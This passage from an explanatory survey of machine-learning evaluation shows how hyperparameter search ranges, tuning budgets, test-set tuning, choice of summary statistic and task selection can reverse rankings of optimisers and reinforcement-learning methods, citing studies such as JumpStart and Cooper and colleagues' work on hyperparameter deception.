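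Tuning everything again at each batch size takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use a rule to adjust the settings instead. Dang and colleagues tested 216 such rules for Muon on language modelling and 648 on image classification. The best rule for language kept the learning rates fixed and raised the weight decay in proportion to the batch size. For images, the best rule raised the learning rates with the square root of the batch size and left the weight decay unchanged. Even within language modelling, the best rule changed between batch sizes of 512,000 and 1 million tokens. A rule can supply a starting point, but researchers still need to search for the best settings.

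Theory also gives reason to expect reversals that no amount of tuning removes. If the loss is shaped like a bowl that is steep in one direction and nearly flat in another, SGD moves slowly along the flat direction. Newton's method divides the step in each direction by the curvature there, so it approaches the bottom equally fast in every direction, but dividing by the small curvature in the flat direction also amplifies the gradient noise. With a fixed amount of data, smaller batches allow more steps but make each one noisier, which favors SGD, while larger batches favor Newton's method. Dang and colleagues prove that, for any large enough amount of data, there is a two-dimensional problem where SGD does better with batches of one example and Newton's method does better with all the data in a single batch, even when both use their best possible learning rate and momentum in each case.

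Holding batch size fixed is therefore a poor choice when comparing optimisers. A reader who can tune it as a nuisance hyperparameter would pick SOAP with batches of 128,000 tokens, which has the lowest loss in the table. But a reader whose hardware needs batches of 2 million tokens to run efficiently would pick Shampoo. A paper for both readers has to study batch size alongside the optimiser and report the best optimiser at each size.

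## Giving each method a fair search range and tuning budget

Every search procedure needs a range of values for each hyperparameter and a limit on the number of runs. Either can determine which method wins, even when the researcher treats all methods alike.

Cooper and colleagues reversed the ranking of two optimisers by removing values from the search grid. They trained a small language model with Nesterov and heavy-ball momentum, tuning only the learning rate. Nesterov did better on the grid 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, but heavy-ball did better on the grid 10, 20, 30, 40. Apart from noise, removing rates can't improve an optimiser's best result, so the ranking must have flipped because Nesterov did worse, presumably because its best rate was one of the five removed. In each experiment the two optimisers had the same grid and the same ten repeats, so a reader who saw only one experiment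 would have had no reason to distrust it.

### A demon who chooses the range

Cooper and colleagues call this hyperparameter deception, and they define it with a thought experiment borrowed from Descartes. A demon wants to mislead us about some claim p, such as "A is better than B". It can run searches with any ranges and seeds it likes and delete the results it doesn't want us to see, but its expected running time is at most t. Write Bp for "we conclude p", and ◇ₜq for "the demon can reliably bring about q within time t". A way of comparing methods is safe if, for every claim p,

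¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p)

In words, the demon can't make us conclude p with one set of choices and the opposite with another. The momentum comparison doesn't meet this condition. The demon is a worst case, but a well-meaning researcher who copies a grid from an older paper could also end up with either result.

The logical remedy is to conclude p only if the results support p and no demon with time t could have produced results supporting the opposite. Usually nobody can check the second condition, so Cooper and colleagues also propose a practical version, a defended random search. The researcher runs K × R random trials, splits them into R groups of K, and draws a conclusion only if all R groups agree on it. They prove that this is safe against a demon with time t when

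R ≥ √(t·e^(γK)/K)

The constant γ limits how much the permitted search distributions can differ, so that no configuration is more than e^γ times as likely under one as under another. Suppose each group has 10 trials and the demon has time for 1,000 trials. If switching distributions can make a configuration at most about 10% more likely (γ = 0.1), 17 groups, or 170 trials, are enough. If switching can make a configuration twice as likely, the researcher needs 320 groups, or 3,200 trials, which is more than the demon has time to run.

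This assumption is strong because a search range gives probability zero to any value it leaves out, so no finite γ covers two ranges with different endpoints. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the paper's own example of Adam, where only one of the two searches varied ε. It helps only after everyone has agreed on the endpoints. Even then, it doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is true, as Cooper and colleagues say. If all the permitted ranges exclude the values where a method performs well, the groups can agree on a false conclusion.

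They tried a looser version on SGD, heavy-ball momentum and Adam, with 200 random runs of each. They drew 11 of the results at random, took a majority vote, and repeated this 10,000 times. "SGD does not beat Adam" won 79% of the votes, and "heavy-ball does not beat Adam" won 83%. A researcher who demands 75% agreement would accept both claims, one who demands 80% would accept only the second, and one who demands 90% would accept neither. However, each result in the vote seems to pair a single run of Adam with a single run of its rival. Many of the heavy-ball runs stayed at 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing on this task, so the vote partly measures how often a random configuration fails rather than which optimiser is better after tuning.

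### Looking for winners at the edge of the range

A simpler precaution is to widen each range until performance gets worse at both ends. Cooper and colleagues did this for Adam's ε, whose usual default is 10⁻⁸, and ended up searching between 10¹⁰ and 10¹², a range few people would have guessed. Orsini and colleagues took a similar precaution with the discriminator's learning rate.

After a search, a researcher can check whether the good configurations cluster at one end of a range. If they do, the best value may be outside it. Omi and colleagues measured how often a configuration had at least one hyperparameter within 5% of either end of its range, and compared the rate in the best tenth of trials with the rate in all trials. The comparison is necessary because, with ten continuous hyperparameters, 65% of random configurations have at least one that close to an end. Among the nine algorithms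 they checked, the median difference was only 0.1 percentage points, so they judged their ranges wide enough.

That count can hide a problem with a single hyperparameter. The largest difference was for conservative Q-learning (CQL), where 83.3% of the best trials had at least one value near an edge, compared with 78.5% of all trials. If one hyperparameter caused this difference, its share of values near an edge would have risen from 10% to about 30%, a good reason to extend its range. CQL also finished last in continuous control, but a narrow range is probably not the main reason, because Omi and colleagues found that the original CQL code did about as well as their tuned version on the tasks they could compare. Still, a separate histogram for each hyperparameter is safer than one pooled count.

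Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, drew such histograms for image and text classifiers. Most of the winning values lay well inside their ranges, but the winning training lengths clustered at the upper limit, which was 141,000 steps for one set of images and 10 epochs for the text tasks. They also used the same range of learning rates for eight pretrained language models, and capped it at 10⁻⁴ because larger rates made some of the models diverge. The cap excludes the published rate for one of the eight, ELECTRA-small, which is 3·10⁻⁴. This does little harm in their study, which compares ways of choosing a configuration, but it would put ELECTRA-small at a disadvantage in a comparison of the models, even though all eight had the same range.

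### What 200 trials per dataset changed

*JumpStart* (Omi and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest study of tuning for algorithms that learn from recorded data. It used nearly a million GPU-hours to train 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. Half of the datasets have continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, and half come from Atari games, where the agent picks from a short list of actions. Five algorithms ran on all the datasets and five only on the continuous ones. At 200 trials per pairing of algorithm and dataset, the full plan would have been 171,000 policies, so the study completed about 95% of it. It searched for configurations with random sampling and with the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, a model-based method that samples more often where good configurations have been common and bad ones rare.

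This is the study in which IQL overtook BCQ after tuning. Omi and colleagues took some care with the untuned comparison, running three seeds and following the original authors' tuning advice where there was any. Many researchers do no more than this for their baselines.

Simple baselines also did better than their reputation suggested. Behavioural cloning was often near the bottom of earlier leaderboards, but with tuning it ranked near the middle in continuous control. A variant that trains only on the higher-scoring recordings ranked first on Atari. The earlier leaderboards used somewhat different datasets, so tuning may not account for the whole improvement.

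Two hundred trials are more than most people can afford, so Omi and colleagues asked how soon a shorter search gives the same answer. To compare rankings they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of algorithms. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D)/(C + D)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. Ten algorithms form 45 pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers τ from 1 to 0.956. Five algorithms form 10 pairs, so the same swap lowers it to 0.8. τ gives every swap of neighbours the same weight, whether they are first and second or ninth and tenth, and whether their performance is nearly equal or very different.

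In continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking took longer to settle. A researcher who stops tuning when the scores level off may therefore find good configurations for every method but still rank the methods incorrectly. This is probably because many of the algorithms have similar scores. On the 28 MuJoCo datasets, which mostly involve simulated robots, seven of the ten algorithms had interquartile means (the average of the middle half of the scores) between 1.017 and 1.035. With gaps this small, a late improvement of 0.01 can move an algorithm up several places.

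On Atari, the ranking after 10 to 25 trials agreed well with the final one, while the best scores kept rising. Part of the difference arises because only five algorithms ran on Atari and one of them, BCQ, was far behind, with an interquartile mean of 0.05 against at least 0.84 for the others. Once a search ranks BCQ last, four of the ten pairs are in the right order, and even a random order for the other four algorithms gives an average τ of 0.4.

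Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a compromise. They measured agreement with their own 200-trial ranking, which a 200-trial search matches by definition, so their curves can't show whether 200 trials were enough.

### Tuning every model on the test set

In supervised learning, researchers are supposed to choose hyperparameters on validation data and report accuracy on separate test data, but many don't. In an October 2026 study, Fregonara and colleagues used 36,000 training runs to measure how much this matters. They tested eight models on each of five classification benchmarks. For every model, they drew 30 random splits of the data and trained 30 random configurations on each split. From each set of 30, they picked the configuration with the highest validation accuracy and the one with the highest test accuracy.

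Tuning on the test set raised every model's average reported accuracy, by less than 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark, and by up to 2.8 points on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. When only one model was tuned this way, 18 of the 40 overtook at least one rival. For example, BERT-base came fifth on RTE with 67.9% when all the models were tuned properly. Tuning it alone on the test set raised its accuracy to 69.6% and moved it to third. When every model was tuned on the test set, its rivals improved too, and it came fifth again.

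With all the models treated alike, the ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks. On each of the other two, the winner stayed the same but one pair of neighbours swapped places, which gives a τ of 0.929 for eight models. In both cases, the two models that swapped differed by much less than the variation between runs.

These are averages over 30 splits, but most papers use only one. Within a single split, tuning everything on the test set reordered 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs on average, depending on the benchmark. Moving to a different split, with proper tuning, reordered 2.5 to 7.2 pairs.

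In comparisons, equal treatment protects the ranking better than it protects the scores, though the study tested only one kind of equal treatment. Every model had the same 30 trials of random search, which doesn't learn from earlier results. By contrast, a model that someone had tuned for months against the same test set could gain more than its rivals. Fregonara and colleagues also didn't test reinforcement learning, where the corresponding mistake is to report results on the seeds used for tuning.

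### Equal trials, equal compute or equal effort

Suppose a researcher gives one of two identical methods 10 random trials and the other 100. Each of the 110 trials is equally likely to be the best, so the method with more trials wins with probability 100/110, or about 91%. Eimer and colleagues therefore recommend giving a new method and its baselines the same budget and the same search space. When methods have different hyperparameters, though, researchers can equalize the budget in more than one way.

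The simplest rule is to give each method the same number of trials. Omi and colleagues mostly followed it, and these are some of their continuous-control figures. ACT and VQ-BeT are imitation methods that predict several actions at a time.

| Algorithm | Hyperparameters tuned | Trials per dataset | Trials per hyperparameter | Length of one trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 6 | 200 | 33 | 50 epochs |
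| ACT | 6 | 190 | 32 | 100 epochs |
| IQL | 7 | 198 | 28 | 500,000 steps |
| BCQ | 11 | 200 | 18 | 500,000 steps |
| VQ-BeT | 12 | 155 | 13 | 300 epochs |

Giving two methods the same number of trials can give them very different amounts of compute. If one trial of a large model takes as long as ten trials of behavioural cloning, then 50 trials of the large model use the same compute as 500 of behavioural cloning. A lab with a fixed amount of hardware has to choose between the two, so equal compute is the better rule for it. For a robot that learns by acting, time on the robot may be the scarce resource, in which case the budget should count steps in the environment.

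Equal effort per hyperparameter would give VQ-BeT twice as many trials as ACT. Even that might not be enough in principle, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. If we only distinguish a high and a low half of each range, ACT has 64 combinations and VQ-BeT has 4,096. In practice, a few hyperparameters usually matter much more than the rest. Omi and colleagues measured each hyperparameter's importance by its rank correlation with the score, and the top three accounted for a median of about 75% of VQ-BeT's total. (Rank correlation can miss interactions, so this may understate the others.)

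Giving a method more trials because it has more hyperparameters rewards its designer for adding them. It seems fairer to give every method the same total tuning budget, measured in whatever resource is scarce, and let each method's advocates decide how to use it. Restricting tuning to the same few hyperparameters for every method also favors some methods over others. In continuous control, the hyperparameter most strongly correlated with the score was the learning rate for ACT and VQ-BeT, but the discount factor for BCQ. Tuning only the learning rate would therefore give ACT most of the benefit of tuning, but BCQ much less.

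### Charging the method for its tuning

In *Position*, Tang and Zhang go further and propose subtracting a penalty for tuning from a method's score. They start from a difference in how much data tuning needs in supervised and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, 81 configurations can all train on the same data, and the amount of data needed to choose among them grows only with the logarithm of their number. A reinforcement learning agent has to gather its own experience by acting, so 81 configurations need 81 sets of experience.

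They prove a lower bound for this setting, where a search has T episodes in total, |Θ| configurations to choose from, and no information about how the algorithm works inside. No such search can guarantee, with probability above one half, a better policy than the best configuration would reach with 2T/|Θ| episodes. For 81 configurations and 81,000 episodes, that is 2,000 episodes. The proof assumes that configurations can't share experience and that the search can't safely drop one that starts badly, because it might catch up and end up best.

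From this they derive two measures. The effective sample complexity is |Θ| times the number of episodes that the best configuration needs to reach a target return. The effective area under the curve is

|Θ| × Σ Vₜ, summed over t = 1, …, T/|Θ|

where Vₜ is the expected return of the best configuration at episode t. It adds up the return over the early part of the learning curve that each configuration could afford, then multiplies by the number of configurations. If the total were 3 million steps, a method with 9 configurations would be scored on its first 333,333 steps and a method with 81 on its first 37,037.

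Tang and Zhang tested three related algorithms on five simulated robots, trying three values of each hyperparameter and running each configuration ten times. The algorithms were GRPO, which has no critic, vanilla PPO, which adds one, and a third that also adds generalised advantage estimation (GAE) and its hyperparameter λ.

| Algorithm | Hyperparameters | Configurations | Place by best result | Place with tuning charged |
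|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 9 | 3rd | 3rd |
| Vanilla PPO | 3 | 27 | 2nd | 1st |
| PPO with GAE | 4 | 81 | 1st | 2nd |

Counting tuning effort reverses the order of the two PPO variants on both measures. GRPO stays last and never reaches the target return on two of the robots, so counting tuning effort doesn't simply favor methods with few hyperparameters.

The tuning penalty depends on how many values go in the grid, which has little to do with the algorithm. Because λ has three values, PPO with GAE must reach the target in less than a third as many episodes as vanilla PPO to beat it on sample complexity. With two values, it would need less than half as many. When λ equals 1, the GAE formula reduces to vanilla PPO's, so vanilla PPO is in effect PPO with GAE and λ fixed at 1. The comparison is therefore between fixing λ at 1 and searching over 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Fixing λ at 0.9 would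 require no more tuning than fixing it at 1.

Another of their experiments suggests that such a compromise could do well. They fixed some of the four hyperparameters at values shared by all five robots and tuned the rest separately for each robot. Tuning one or two usually gave better effective scores than tuning all four, and the best single hyperparameter to tune was λ. So tuning λ seems worth the effort, but tuning the other three may not be. However, they chose the shared values after seeing results on the same robots, and didn't count the effort of finding them.

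Good hyperparameter values found on other tasks can be reused without further tuning. Omi and colleagues took the best tenth of trials from their other environments and used the median of each numerical hyperparameter as a new default. On 25 held-out environments, the interquartile mean rose from 0.47 with a software library's defaults to 0.70, without any tuning on those environments. A full search reached 0.93. Counting the full grid as every user's tuning budget ignores this, because it assumes that nobody has used the algorithm before.

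### Whether every grid point has to be paid for

The lower bound covers the worst case, in which poor early results don't predict the final result. Eimer and colleagues tested how well small budgets work on more ordinary problems. They tuned PPO on three robots in the Brax simulator and IDAAC on three video games from the Procgen benchmark, for which it was designed. The budgets were equivalent to 16 and 64 full training runs. IDAAC's developers had used 810 runs to tune it by hand. Nobody had reported how the Brax baseline was tuned.

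Their best tool was DEHB, which gives many configurations a short training run and continues only with the most promising. That is precisely what the second premise of the lower bound forbids. These are the mean ranks over the three tasks in each benchmark, where lower is better and methods can tie:

| | Brax, 16 runs | Brax, 64 runs | Procgen, 16 runs | Procgen, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned baseline | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
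| DEHB | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Random search | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

On Procgen, DEHB had a better mean rank than the hand-tuned settings with less than a twelfth of the runs, and even with a fiftieth. The margin is small, because the hand-tuned settings' mean rank of 1.3 over three tasks means that they shared first place on two of them. Random search did worse than the hand-tuned settings throughout, so a small budget is enough only with a suitable tuning method.

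In a smaller experiment, they tuned 11 of PPO's hyperparameters on the Acrobot task with a budget of 10 full runs. A grid with three values for each has 177,147 points, and Tang and Zhang's formula would multiply the amount of training counted for PPO by that number. DEHB and random search both found settings that did about as well as the best single run in a 125-run sweep. This is weaker evidence than the Procgen result because the scores come from the tuning seeds, and DEHB's settings did much worse on new seeds.

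Dropping configurations early works when the good ones are ahead from the start. They mostly were in Eimer and colleagues' sweeps, but they aren't always in language-model pretraining. The compute needed to tune a method therefore depends on the shape of its learning curves as well as its number of hyperparameters. Counting the runs each method's search actually used would reflect both. Plotting the best score found after 5, 10, 25 and 50 runs does this without a formula, and if two methods' lines cross, readers can see which is better for their budget.

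## Choosing which result of the sweep to report

A sweep produces hundreds of scores for each method, but most papers report only one number per method. That number can be chosen in several sensible ways, and the choice can change which method comes out ahead.

Suppose two methods have each run 100 random configurations. The numbers are again invented, on the scale where the expert scores 1. For Method A, 60 configurations score 0.80 and the other 40 score 0.60. Method B is more sensitive to its hyperparameters, with 10 configurations scoring 0.95 and the other 90 scoring 0.50.

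| Summary | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-found configuration | 0.80 | 0.95 | How good is the method after a search of 100 runs? |
| 95th percentile | 0.80 | 0.95 | How good is it after a search of about 13 runs? |
| Share of the top 5% of all 200 runs | 0% | 100% | Which method should the next sweep keep? |
| Average of the top quarter | 0.80 | 0.68 | How good are its better configurations as a group? |
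| Average | 0.72 | 0.545 | How good is it with one random configuration? |

### Percentiles as a stand-in for tuning

Reporting the best configuration found suits a reader who will repeat the whole search. Its score tends to rise with the number of runs, so it means little without that number. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) showed that in supervised learning, when validation scores predicted test scores, training more models raised the expected test score of the model with the best validation score. The paper adds that researchers usually don't report how many experiments they ran. The best run may also have scored highest partly because of a lucky seed.

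Orsini and colleagues instead ranked their regularisers by conditional 95th percentile. For a regulariser such as dropout, this is the score that 5% of the runs using it exceed. Each regulariser had about 3,170 runs per task in their main sweep, so about 160 runs scored above the percentile, and one lucky run could hardly change it.

The 95th percentile also approximates the typical best result of a short random search. The chance that n random configurations all miss the best 5% is 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.51 for n = 13, so a researcher who tries 13 has about an even chance of beating the 95th percentile. By the same calculation, the 75th percentile corresponds to the typical best result of two or three runs, the 90th to that of about seven and the 99th to that of about 69.

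Reporting the 95th percentile favours methods that are less sensitive to their settings. If only 4 of B's configurations scored 0.95, instead of 10, its 95th percentile would drop from 0.95 to 0.50 and A would win by 0.30, although B's best-found score would not change. A method gets no credit for a good region that covers less than a twentieth of the search space. That is reasonable if the reader will try a dozen random configurations, but harsh if they will try hundreds or can look up where the good region lies.

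The same calculation shows how much a sweep can penalise an option that needs a low discriminator learning rate. Suppose the best unregularised runs all used the lowest of the six rates. The top 5% of unregularised runs would then be the top 30% of those at the lowest rate. The 95th percentile of all unregularised runs would therefore be only the 70th percentile among those with a suitable rate, which is the typical best result of about two trials. For a regulariser that works equally well at every rate, the 95th percentile would still be the typical best result of 13 trials.

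The share of each option among the top 5% of runs has the same bias. If eight regularisers appear equally often in a sweep and make no difference, each should make up about 12.5% of the top runs. A much larger share is a good reason to keep an option in the next sweep, but it doesn't measure how high the scores are.

Omi and colleagues compared two of these summaries on real data. They retrained the configuration at the 95th percentile of each search with five new seeds, and separately averaged the top quarter of the original runs. The two rankings agreed closely. Kendall's τ was 0.94 on one summary measure and 0.83 on the other, so about 3% and 8% of the pairs changed order. Averaging the top quarter is attractive because it requires no extra training. But the two summaries disagree about A and B in the invented table, because B's good configurations are rare. They probably agreed for Omi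 and colleagues because scores in the top quarter of their searches varied little.

### The best score expected from n trials

Plotting the expected best score against the number of trials shows how an algorithm performs across a range of tuning budgets, whereas a percentile reflects only one. *Show Your Work* (2019), a paper on language processing, explains how to estimate this curve from a single random search.

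Sort the N scores from worst to best, v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ v_N, and imagine drawing n of them at random, allowing repeats. The chance that every draw comes from the lowest i scores is (i/N)ⁿ. The chance that vᵢ is the best draw is therefore (i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ, which gives

expected best of n = Σ vᵢ × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ], summed over i = 1, …, N

If four runs score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and n = 2, the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. The expected best of two is 0.69, compared with an average score of 0.55.

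For the two invented methods, the formula reduces to 0.80 − 0.20 × 0.4ⁿ for A and 0.95 − 0.45 × 0.9ⁿ for B:

| Trials | 1 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.720 | 0.798 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| B | 0.545 | 0.684 | 0.793 | 0.809 | 0.918 | 0.948 |

The curves cross between 10 and 11 trials. A is the better choice for someone who can run only five trials, and B is better for someone who can run 25.

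The formula assumes that the trials are independent, as in random search. In Bayesian optimisation, earlier results influence later choices, so a researcher has to repeat the whole search to get an average curve. The estimate is also slightly too low, because real searches rarely try the same configuration twice. Without repeats, the expected best of two in the four-run example would be 0.73. The right-hand end of the curve is unreliable too. With 100 runs and n = 100, the single best run has 63% of the weight, which makes the curve nearly as unreliable there as the best-found score.

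*Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) describes a test of how often such estimates pick the wrong winner. The test used 100 random trials each for a convolutional network and a simpler text classifier, and the network had the higher expected score at every budget. For each smaller search size tested, between 15 and 30 trials, it drew 50,000 samples from the original trials and counted how often the simpler classifier had the higher estimate. Anyone with one large sweep can run the same test before relying on smaller ones.

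### One configuration for each task, or one for all

Most papers compare methods on several tasks, so they also have to decide whether a method may change its configuration from task to task. This can reverse a ranking too. Suppose method C has three configurations and method D has one that is its best on both tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, configuration 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
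| C, configuration 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| C, configuration 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| D, best configuration | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

C averages 0.95 and beats D when tuned separately for each task, but its best average with one configuration for both tasks is 0.70, which is lower than D's.

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this difference into a measure. Let Γ(e, h) be a method's score on task e with configuration h, rescaled so that tasks are comparable. Its sensitivity is

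Φ = average over e of [max over h of Γ(e, h)] − max over h of [average over e of Γ(e, h)]

Method C has a sensitivity of 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, and D has a sensitivity of 0. Both terms come from the same sweep, so computing Φ takes no extra training.

Adkins and colleagues applied it to PPO with six kinds of normalisation, which many people believe make PPO easier to tune. Three rescale the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better an action was than the policy's usual behaviour. One compresses the critic's targets, and two rescale or compress the observations. For plain PPO and each variant, they trained 625 configurations on five simulated robots with 200 seeds each, about 4.4 million runs in total. The configurations varied four hyperparameters: the learning rates of the policy and the critic, the weight on random exploration, and λ.

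No variant both raised the score with per-robot tuning and lowered the sensitivity. All three kinds of advantage normalisation raised the score and the sensitivity. Standardising the advantage within each batch raised the score by more than the sensitivity. The other two, which divide the advantage by the spread between high and low percentiles of recent returns, raised the sensitivity by more than the score.

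By definition, the score with one shared configuration is the per-task score minus Φ. Percentile scaling therefore beats plain PPO when each robot gets its own configuration and loses to it when all five share one. This may be because the policy's listed learning rates vary more across robots with percentile scaling, from 10⁻⁵ on Hopper to 10⁻² on Swimmer. Plain PPO uses 10⁻⁴ on every robot except Hopper, where it uses 10⁻⁵.

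Compressing the critic's targets lowered the score and may have raised the sensitivity slightly. Adkins and colleagues suspect that rewards on these robots vary too little for compression to help. Observation normalisation may have lowered the sensitivity, but the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure. Dropping any one robot left most of the comparisons with plain PPO unchanged. Still, Φ depends on the tasks and the grid, and someone could make a method look less sensitive by adding easy tasks on which every configuration does well.

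Two methods can have the same sensitivity even if one needs a single hyperparameter retuned and the other needs ten. Adkins and colleagues therefore also measure effective hyperparameter dimensionality, the smallest number of hyperparameters that must change between tasks, starting from the best shared configuration, to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. For several variants, the score levelled off after three hyperparameters were tuned, while for others it rose almost linearly up to all four. The ranking of plain PPO and percentile scaling also depended on how many hyperparameters could be tuned. If only one could vary between robots, the best choice was λ for plain PPO but the critic's learning rate for percentile scaling, so a study that retuned only λ would have favoured plain PPO.

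### Making every method use one configuration

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, make the shared configuration the rule. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run every configuration on every task with a few seeds, such as three.
2. Convert each score to the share of all runs on that task, from all methods and configurations, that did worse.
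3. Pick the configuration with the highest average across tasks.
4. Run that one configuration again on every task with many more seeds, and report those scores.

They tested it on six small control tasks with DQN, its variant DeepQ and two simpler algorithms. The four algorithms ranked in the same order as when they were tuned separately for each task, but their scores fell considerably, in some cases by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepQ looked reliable on every task when tuned separately, but with one configuration for all six it did worse than a random policy on Cliff World and Lunar Lander, because the best compromise gave up performance on those two tasks.

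Averaging over tasks also makes the choice of configuration less noisy. Patterson and colleagues simulated 10,000 experiments that each used three tuning seeds and 250 evaluation seeds. The overall ranking of the algorithms was correct in every experiment, but the rankings on individual tasks were less consistent.

A common shortcut is to tune on a few tasks and then evaluate on all of them. An early proposal for Atari was to tune on five of the 57 games. When Patterson and colleagues tuned on two random tasks out of six, the ranking of the algorithms varied widely between simulated experiments, even with 100 seeds per configuration. Two tasks are very few, so this doesn't prove that tuning on five Atari games is unreliable, but it is a good reason to check.

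Patterson and colleagues also used the benchmark to settle an old question about DDPG, an algorithm that explores by adding random noise to its actions. Some researchers thought noise that drifts smoothly over time worked better than independent noise at every step. On 28 simulated control tasks, with 36 configurations for each kind of noise, the drifting noise did better on only 10, and the averages hardly differed. Patterson and colleagues consider the question settled. That holds for people who want one configuration for every task, but one kind of noise could still be better on a particular robot after tuning for that robot.

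*On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* tested which hyperparameter choices can carry over between settings. It varied 12 hyperparameters of two Atari agents (a Rainbow retuned for small amounts of data and a relative of DQN) on 26 games and with two amounts of training data, for a total of 108,000 runs. For each value of a hyperparameter, the study took the difference between its best and worst rank across the settings being compared and divided it by the largest possible difference. The average over values is 0 if the ranking never changes and approaches 1 if every value is sometimes best and sometimes worst.

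Good hyperparameter values mostly carried over from one agent to the other, with scores below 0.5 throughout, but they mostly didn't carry over from 100,000 agent steps to 40 million frames of play. The least consistent hyperparameters across that change in training length were how often the network updates and Adam's ε, which most people don't tune. Consistency was worst between games. For example, the ranking of batch sizes on Kangaroo was nearly the reverse of the ranking on Gopher.

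Part of the contrast between agents and games probably comes from how the score is calculated. It is the difference between a value's best and worst rank, which can grow but not shrink as more agents or games are compared, and there were two agents but 26 games. For a hyperparameter with five values, two unrelated rankings would score 0.4 on average, and 26 would score almost 1. So a score below 0.5 between the agents is weak evidence that good values for one agent carry over to the other. The evidence about games is stronger, because if values rank in opposite orders on two games, that doesn't depend on how many other games the study included.

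The study concludes that a single set of hyperparameters will never be enough for strong performance on every game. The shared-configuration benchmark is still useful because some users, like the data-centre operator, can't tune on the job. But a researcher who wants the best player for each game should tune for each one separately.

### The choice of tasks can pick the winner

Any average over tasks also depends on which tasks are in it. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* compares DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of Atari games and finds that their ranking can change dramatically depending on the subset. The same game can also differ between software libraries. Two popular libraries end an episode when the player loses a life and two others don't, and this setting alone had a large effect on DQN's scores. The paper recommends tuning and evaluating on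 separate games, and focusing less on aggregate scores and more on the results for each game.

Omi and colleagues measured the problem on their 57 continuous-control datasets, where ACT ranked first overall. They drew 2,000 random subsets of each size and counted how often another algorithm came first on both of their summary measures:

| Datasets in the subset | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
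| Different winner | 24.7% | 23.8% | 20.8% | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets, a subset still produced a different winner from the full ranking about 10% of the time. These subsets came from the same 57 datasets as the full ranking, so a new benchmark of the same size would probably produce a different winner more often. However, a change of winner may reflect only a tiny difference in score.

Someone who wants a particular algorithm to win can make that much more likely by choosing the datasets. Among the subsets they drew at random, Omi and colleagues found some of 10 or 12 datasets on which ACT, BCQ or Decision Transformer clearly ranked first. Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a target return, was originally evaluated on a similar number for continuous control, 12 pairings of environment and dataset.

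Rankings also changed with the source of the demonstrations. ACT led on demonstrations from people, BCQ led on those from scripted controllers, and, by one measure, IQL led on those from reinforcement learning agents. Agreement between the rankings for different sources, measured by Kendall's τ, averaged about 0.17, compared with 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. This extends the difference that Orsini and colleagues saw between human and synthetic demonstrations on two tasks.

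The case against aggregates is strong, but differences on single games can arise by chance. A researcher who compares two identical algorithms on 26 games, testing each game at the usual 5% level, will on average find a "significant" difference in one or two. Patterson and colleagues found that a few tuning seeds were enough to establish the overall order but not the order on individual tasks. It is better to publish the score for every task next to the average, so that readers can average over the tasks they care about.

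### Choosing a configuration without the true reward

Every summary so far needs a score for each run. In imitation learning, researchers usually take that score from the task's own reward, although imitation learning is meant for people who don't have one. If they did, they could train the agent on it directly. *SynIL* (2026), a method for learning from imperfect demonstrations, still used the true reward for tuning, setting one of its hyperparameters by hand to get the highest correlation with that reward.

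Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, tested what happens without it. They trained behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation learning and PWIL, which rewards the agent for keeping its states and actions close to the expert's, on five walking robots and four hand tasks. Each algorithm had 100 configurations and five seeds per task. They then simulated 100 practitioners, who each looked at 25 of the configurations and chose one by a substitute for the reward:

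- *Action error* is the average squared difference between the agent's action and the expert's in situations from the demonstrations.
- *State divergence* is the Wasserstein distance between the states the agent visits and those the expert visited, roughly how far one cloud of points has to move to become the other.
- *Random network distillation* trains a network on the expert's data to predict the output of a fixed random network. Large errors on the agent's data suggest that the agent has gone somewhere the expert didn't.
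- *Imitation return* is the reward that the imitation algorithm itself constructs, such as the one from the discriminator.

State divergence worked best for all three algorithms. When the practitioners used it to choose both the algorithm and the configuration, their agents roughly matched the demonstrator's return on both groups of tasks. Action error did worse, because it doesn't measure where the agent's mistakes lead. Random network distillation worked well on the walking robots but not on the hand tasks. The imitation return was usually worse still. In adversarial imitation the discriminator keeps changing, so its rewards aren't comparable across runs. Using held-out demonstrations instead of training ones made little difference.

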